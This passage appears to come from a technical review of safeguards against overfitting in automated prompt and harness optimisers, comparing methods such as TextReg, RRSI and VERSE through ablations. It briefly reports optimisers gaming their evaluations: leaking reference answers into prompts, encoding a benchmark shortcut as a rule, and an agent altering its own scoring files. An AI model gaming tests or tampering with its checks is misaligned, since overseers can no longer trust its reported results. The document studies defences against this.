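Developers have responded to these failures with filters, limits and gates. Some act on the feedback before the proposer writes a rewrite, some decide which rewrites the search keeps, and some apply to the finished prompt or harness. Most papers that introduce a safeguard report that their optimiser does better on new cases than an older one. The safeguard may not be the reason, because the new optimiser usually differs in other ways too. Testing this requires an ablation, in which researchers remove the safeguard and keep everything else the same. Several of the papers below include only a partial ablation, or none.

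### Sorting the feedback

Fu and colleagues, who used the rule about tomatoes to illustrate overfitting, built TextReg to keep such rules out of prompts. It starts from a measure of how inefficient a prompt $p$ is:

$$I(p) = L(p)\,\bigl(1-\bar s(p)\bigr).$$

$L(p)$ is the prompt's length in tokens, and $\bar s(p)$ is the average scope of its rules, where a rule's scope is the share of inputs it matters for. Suppose a 200-token prompt has two general rules with a scope of 1 and two narrow rules with a scope of 0.1. The average scope is 0.55, so $I$ is 90. Adding another narrow rule of 40 tokens raises $I$ to about 130, but adding a general rule of 40 tokens lowers it to about 86. The measure therefore penalises length only to the extent that the rules are narrow.

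Ideally, an optimiser would minimise the training error plus a multiple of $I$. TextReg never calculates $I$, because nobody can measure a rule's scope directly. It approximates the goal in three stages:

1. A language model reads each piece of feedback along with the training cases behind it, and labels it a general rule, a case patch or a matter of style. It also consults a list of earlier rules and how often each has come up, since a rule that keeps recurring is more likely to be general. TextReg passes on only the general rules.
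2. TextReg compares the latest prompt with the one before. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, a language model writes advice on shortening it. If a language model judges that the rules have become narrower, the advice is to generalise them.
3. The proposer writes the next prompt from the filtered feedback and this advice. The feedback takes priority, so a necessary correction can stay even if it is long.

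Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on versions with five and seven. TextReg's largest gain over TextGrad was 11.8 points, from 46.1% to 57.9%, on five-object ordering puzzles with the small model Phi-3.5 Mini. But a fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 57.0% on the same puzzles, so most of TextReg's gain came from avoiding the damage that TextGrad did.

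Averages over four small task models give a better picture:

| Test puzzles | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad, as many calls as TextReg | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 55.2% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Ordering seven objects | 49.3% | 46.1% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Tracking five objects | 56.5% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 68.4% |
| Tracking seven objects | 52.0% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 64.1% |

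TextReg makes about twice as many optimiser calls as TextGrad. When Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad a similar number of calls, by having it pick the best of eight rewrites at each step, TextReg's average lead fell from 7.0 points to 2.3. The extra calls could therefore explain about two thirds of TextReg's gain, though not all of it, as Fu and colleagues note.

In the ablation, removing any one of the three stages lowered average accuracy on the harder puzzles with all four models, which supports the design. A plain penalty on length also did worse than TextReg. A full run cost \$0.98 instead of \$0.63, and the final prompts were less than half as long as TextGrad's. On new puzzles with three objects, TextReg scored about two points lower than TextGrad, so TextGrad would be slightly better for a developer who will only see such puzzles.

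### Rejecting leaked answers

A filter can also look for the answers themselves. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) uses one in AGOPS, which writes guidelines on what people should include in their prompts. For example, a coding guideline might remind them to say whether a function should preserve the order of a list.

Testing every guideline on real people would be too slow, so a language model simulates the user. It reads a vague request, the guideline and the reference answer, which represents what a real user would know. It then writes a fuller prompt for a second model to solve. The easiest way for it to succeed is to copy the reference answer into the prompt.

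AGOPS therefore breaks the request, the prompt and the answer into short overlapping strings of characters. With $Q$, $P$ and $A$ for the three sets of strings, the leak score is

$$\lambda = \frac{|(P\cap A)\setminus Q|}{|A\setminus Q|},$$

the share of the answer's strings that appear in the prompt but were not already in the request. If the score is above a threshold, AGOPS discards the prompt and asks for another. After a fixed number of failures it uses the original request, so copying earns nothing.

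The score stays low if the prompt paraphrases the answer or gives only the last line of a long solution. For example, if a 400-character solution ends in "42", a prompt that copies only the "42" reproduces almost none of the solution's strings. Richter and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. They tell the simulated user not to copy or rephrase the answer, and they reject prompts with phrases such as "The final answer is". The guidelines raised performance by between 15.5% and 81.7% on average, but those figures are for the whole method and don't show how much the filter contributed.

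### Admitting only general changes

Coding agents can hide task-specific knowledge in many places besides the prompt. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to all of them: no edit may name a task, a test, or a function or file from the code under repair, and no code may check for words that occur only in particular tasks. The agent must ask itself, "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?"

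The instructions give the example of an edit that widens one format branch to handle one more format, which is an answer to a particular task. The acceptable version is a criterion that a wrong value should be fixed in the shared function if the function passes it to several callers, and locally if the value is wrong in only one situation.

Another rule allows new code only if it performs an action, such as running the relevant test and returning the error. Advice must go in the prompt or memory, because code that only inserts advice relies on surface signs that don't reliably show when the advice applies.

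The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified. Each of the last two rows adds a part to the row above:

| Harness | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| Search with the rules on edits | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Plus the agent's own complaints about the harness | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Plus separate tracks for code and advice, merged each round | 66.0% | 60.4% |

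The rules plausibly help, but the comparison with AHE doesn't isolate their effect. On the held-out tasks, the search with the rules kept 85% of its gain, while AHE kept about a third. AHE differs in other respects too, and there is no run of the same search without the rules. Zhang and colleagues started their ablation from the original harness, so the third row adds the search and the rules together.

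The rows also show that, even with the rules in force, an extra source of feedback can raise the search score while the held-out score falls. With 450 tasks, though, the 2.6-point fall could be due to chance.

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) places a similar check before scoring. A language model reads the code changes and rejects any that contain task names, particular values or answers. Because the check comes first, a rejected candidate never gets an inflated score, which could otherwise lead to more rewrites in the same direction.

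### Smaller edits and stricter acceptance

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has a validation gate that accepts an edit to its advice document only if the score rises. It also limits each step to, normally, at most four additions, deletions or replacements, falling to two later in the run. Rejected edits are shown to the proposer to keep it from trying them again.

With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt raised the average test score over six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3%. The final documents had 379 to 1,995 tokens after one to four accepted edits. Giummarra and colleagues found much smaller gains on other tasks, where most of SkillOpt's validation gain disappeared on the test set.

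On LiveMath, one of the six benchmarks, the score rose from 37.6% to 66.9% after a single accepted edit. Yang and colleagues quote a rule from the resulting document, "prefer a justified stronger-result option over true but weaker corollaries", and present it as a general procedure. It is very close to the shortcut that Ding and colleagues later found, in which the option mentioning a stronger result is always right. The edit got past all of SkillOpt's safeguards because it was small, passed validation and worked on held-out questions.

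Removing the limit on edits lowered the scores on three benchmarks by 2.5, 1.8 and 4.0 points. The size of the limit hardly seemed to matter, since 16 edits per step did about as well as four. Two runs that appear to have used the same default settings scored 56.5% and 61.3% on LiveMath, so a four-point difference on that benchmark is weak evidence. Removing the memory of rejected edits lowered scores by between 1.6 and 4.6 points. All of these comparisons kept the validation gate. A run used between 21 and 214 million tokens, but using the finished document requires no extra model calls.

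RRSI also limits each candidate to three or four edits at first and eventually to one, which makes it easier to tell which edit changed the score. Its main addition is an acceptance rule based on measured noise. Xia and colleagues first run the unchanged harness several times to measure how much its score varies. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with two runs of each of the 89 tasks, this noise band was 1.7 points, or three runs out of 178. A candidate can't replace the current harness if its score is below the best so far by more than the noise band.

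Larger gains also have to justify their cost. If $\Delta S$ is the gain and $\Delta C$ the relative increase in tokens, a gain above the noise band passes only if

$$\Delta C \le \beta_0+\beta_1\,\Delta S.$$

For the coding tasks, $\beta_0$ is 0.10 and $\beta_1$ is 44.5. A candidate that solves four more of the 178 runs may therefore use 110% more tokens, a generous allowance. In the coding runs, a candidate whose gain is within the noise band must also save tokens or introduce a new kind of component. RRSI also prompts the proposer to delete parts whose recent edits have brought no gain.

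Xia and colleagues tested these rules in two groups. The search used 120 legal tasks. The last column is an average over three other benchmarks of office work:

| Version | Tokens per task (millions) | 120 search tasks | 40 held-out legal tasks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 1.56 | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 2.42 | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |
| Without the limits on proposals | 2.69 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 |
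| Without the acceptance rules | 3.59 | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 |
| Search without any of the rules | 3.80 | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |

This is one of the better ablations, although it doesn't separate the effects of the individual rules. The four searches scored within half a point of each other on the held-out legal tasks, and only the other benchmarks clearly distinguished them. A team that tested on 40 more legal tasks would have concluded that the rules made no difference to quality.

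RRSI's harness still uses 55% more tokens than the original, which wasn't tested with the same budget, so some of the gain may come from test-time scaling. The gain that transferred from Terminal-Bench to SWE-bench Verified was small, with the score rising from 82.0% to 83.8%. Language models scored the legal tasks and the other office benchmarks, but RRSI also gained 4.3 points on an unseen set of engineering problems scored by simulators, which a persuasive style can't influence.

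### Trying an edit before submitting it

The safeguards so far filter or limit what the proposer writes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, try to make the diagnosis more accurate. Suppose a tool call failed, and the trace fits a timeout almost as well as a wrong argument. Let $b$ measure the overlap between the evidence expected under the two causes, from 0 when the evidence settles the matter to 1 when it is useless. If the causes have probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, the chance of picking the wrong repair is at least

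$$q(1-q)\,b^2,$$

however cleverly the proposer reads the trace. With equally likely causes and an overlap of 0.9, that is 20%. Only new evidence can lower it.

VERSE gets new evidence by running experiments. It cuts a failed run down to the few steps that still produce the error. In one study, this reduced the median length from 129 steps to 8. The proposer can then remove or replace a step to see whether the failure depends on it, and can try a draft edit on up to three training tasks. A task counts as fixed only if it passes twice. The proposer can also rewrite its own tools and instructions between rounds.

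Wang and colleagues used 110 training tasks and 50 validation tasks from software issues released up to February 2026. The test set was the March 2026 release, with 108 tasks in Python, and a further test used 107 tasks from July 2026, mostly in other programming languages. The proposer never saw the content of a validation task, but it was told which ones each edit had fixed or broken. They added VERSE to four optimisers, including two not mentioned so far, Self-Harness and HarnessX:

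| Optimiser | March, alone | March, with VERSE | July, alone | July, with VERSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 39.2% | 42.3% | 28.7% | 37.7% |
| AHE | 34.0% | 35.2% | 26.2% | 30.2% |
| Self-Harness | 29.6% | 34.9% | 29.3% | 30.2% |
| HarnessX | 32.7% | 35.8% | 27.4% | 37.7% |

The original harness scored 34.0% and 27.4%. VERSE did better in all eight comparisons, but each search ran only once, and some differences are about a point. For HarnessX alone, validation had selected the original harness, which scored 32.7% in March on a retest, so rerunning the same harness can easily change its score by a point.

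The newer release showed that Meta-Harness's gain over the original harness had fallen from about 5 points in March to about 1 in July. Every run here used separate sets of cases, which don't improve a harness but do show how much of a gain is left.

The ablation gives less support for trying edits first. On AHE, with the proposer's own tools fixed, the full method scored 38.0% in March. It scored 37.7% without the ability to run drafts and 35.8% without the analysis of failed runs. The proposer had stopped trying drafts after the second round because none of the edits in its first nine trials had worked.

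In the logs of 18 searches, only 17 of 170 draft trials showed a fix for a failing task the draft was aimed at. Submitted edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes in outcome that recurred on a rerun. Half of all the changes did not recur. Trying drafts took only 2 to 7% of the task model's runs, a small share for what it reveals. It works best if the proposer also tries drafts on tasks that already pass. Proposers that could rewrite their own tools did this in 34 of 81 trials, and the others in 2 of 89.

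### Drawing each batch from several benchmarks

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, the same model solves the tasks and rewrites the harness. Each of the first five rounds uses 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks. The harness may grow by at most 500 lines in the first round and 100 in the fifth.

On held-out tasks from the five benchmarks, the average score rose by 5.3 points with GLM-5.3 and 5.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol. It rose by 1.9 points with GLM-5.3-Flash, which could be chance, and fell by 9.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna. On five unseen benchmarks, the harness from GPT-5.6 Sol gained 12.5 points on average, but nearly all of this came from one benchmark, where the original harness had crashed whenever a search printed too much text. The new harness shortened long outputs. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could also be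 chance.

No experiment compares mixed batches with batches from a single benchmark, so the effect of mixing is unknown. In one failure, GPT-5.6 Luna's harness deleted old messages to save space, including the user's requests, and runs became longer because the model had lost information it needed. Luna wrongly attributed the longer runs to pointless repetition and cut the limit on saved history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds.

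In a later stage, GPT-5.6 Sol added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible to complete. It had reread 20 previously solved tasks to prevent this kind of damage, but none came from that category. The score on that category's benchmark fell from 47% to 38%. The method accepts any new version that runs, without comparing its score with the old one's. Mixed batches show the proposer a wider range of examples, but they can't replace comparing the two versions.

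### After the search

After the search finishes, a developer can delete suspicious text and score the result again, as Lumer and colleagues did with their research agent's memorised answers. This test needs no further search, but 100 cases are too few to show that a deletion is harmless.

Reading the changes takes little effort for a document of 2,000 tokens and much more for hundreds of lines of code. A reviewer will spot a table of household objects immediately but may miss a faulty rule that sounds sensible, as the LiveMath rule did to the people who published it.

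The last check is a test set that the optimiser could not reach. Written instructions are a weak barrier, since an agent in an earlier example altered its own scoring files. HarnessOpt-Bench, a Scale Labs benchmark of how well models optimise harnesses, uses a technical barrier. The optimiser receives a starting harness, graded feedback and a fixed budget of evaluations, then submits one final candidate. A protected environment outside the optimiser's control runs the evaluations, counts the resources used and keeps the test cases out of reach throughout the search. The benchmark then scores the candidate by its gain over the starting harness on the test cases.

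This prevents the optimiser from reading the test answers or running extra evaluations unnoticed. It does not address shortcuts that the test cases share with the search cases. To deal with those, a developer has to change how the cases are presented, as CHASE does, or find cases from another source.

### Objections

Every gate uses cases that could have gone into training or the final test, and a rewrite can easily pass a small gate by luck. Suppose a rewrite changes the outcome of 10 cases out of 50 and is as likely to break each one as to fix it. A gate that accepts any net improvement will pass this rewrite about 38% of the time. Requiring at least four more fixes than breaks lowers that to 17%. But it also lowers the pass rate from 63% to 38% for a rewrite that really does help, fixing on average six cases for every four it breaks.

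Strict gates can also stop the search. On GSM8K, Fu and colleagues found that a rule against any drop in validation accuracy let through at most three of 12 updates, so they allowed drops of up to one point. Reusing the gate for many candidates brings back selection inflation. This may be why choosing by validation score had mixed effects in Ding and colleagues' study, and why STEVE's check on solved cases helped less on large test sets.

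Filters that look for fixed patterns catch only what their designers thought of. Using a language model as the filter catches more, but the model can also misjudge what is general, and nobody has measured how often TextReg's labels are right.

Safeguards can also block knowledge that the pipeline needs. The rules in HarnessCompass forbid naming a function from the code under repair, which is sensible for a harness meant for any repository. But a company that maintains one large program wants its harness to name the function that handles payments, and the same rule would prevent that. Similarly, tuning a support pipeline is meant to add facts such as refund deadlines and product names, even though they look like overfitting in a benchmark.

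### A protocol for 300 labelled cases

Suppose a team has 300 labelled customer requests and a pipeline that decides whether each customer is due a refund. The following procedure combines the safeguards that need fewer resources. Its numbers are based on the assumption that a typical rewrite changes the outcome of 20% of cases.

1. Group the requests by customer, so that related cases stay together, and split them into 50 for training, 100 for validation and 150 for a sealed test. By the earlier formula for test sizes, 150 cases can reliably detect a gain of about 10 points. If the team needs to detect 5 points, it should label more cases before it starts.
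2. Store the sealed cases and the scorer on a machine that the optimiser can't access. Run the original pipeline twice on the validation set to see how many outcomes change without any edit.
3. Write down which facts the prompt may contain. Refund deadlines and product names are allowed, but customer names, order numbers and the decisions in individual cases are not. Reject any rewrite that breaks this rule before scoring it.
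4. Show the proposer failed and solved training cases, and allow one or two changes per rewrite. Try each draft twice on the three failures it is meant to fix, and once on ten solved cases. Drop it if it fixes nothing or breaks several.
5. Send at most 20 drafts to validation, and give the proposer only the overall scores. Consider a draft only if it fixes at least eight more cases than it breaks, compared with the original pipeline. A worthless draft has about a 6% chance of passing, and one with a true gain of eight points about a 60% chance.
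6. Read the best candidate line by line. Delete whatever has no clear purpose and run the shorter version on the validation set. Then rename the input fields or reorder the documents, if these may change in use, and check that the gain remains.
7. Freeze the candidate and run it once on the sealed cases, alongside the original pipeline and a version of the original that spends the same number of model calls.

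With 40 drafts, this takes about 3,500 pipeline runs, more than half of them for validation. If all 20 were worthless, about one would still pass on average, and the sealed test is there to catch it.

Suppose the final pipeline fixes 22 of the 150 sealed cases and breaks 8. The net gain is 9.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 16, and McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.016. The team should still read the eight broken cases. If six of them involve purchases in a foreign currency, the rewrite has probably damaged a rule about exchange rates, and the team should repair it before release despite the average gain. The 150 cases will then have influenced the design, so the repaired pipeline needs newly labelled requests for its final test. The old cases can join the training and validation sets.
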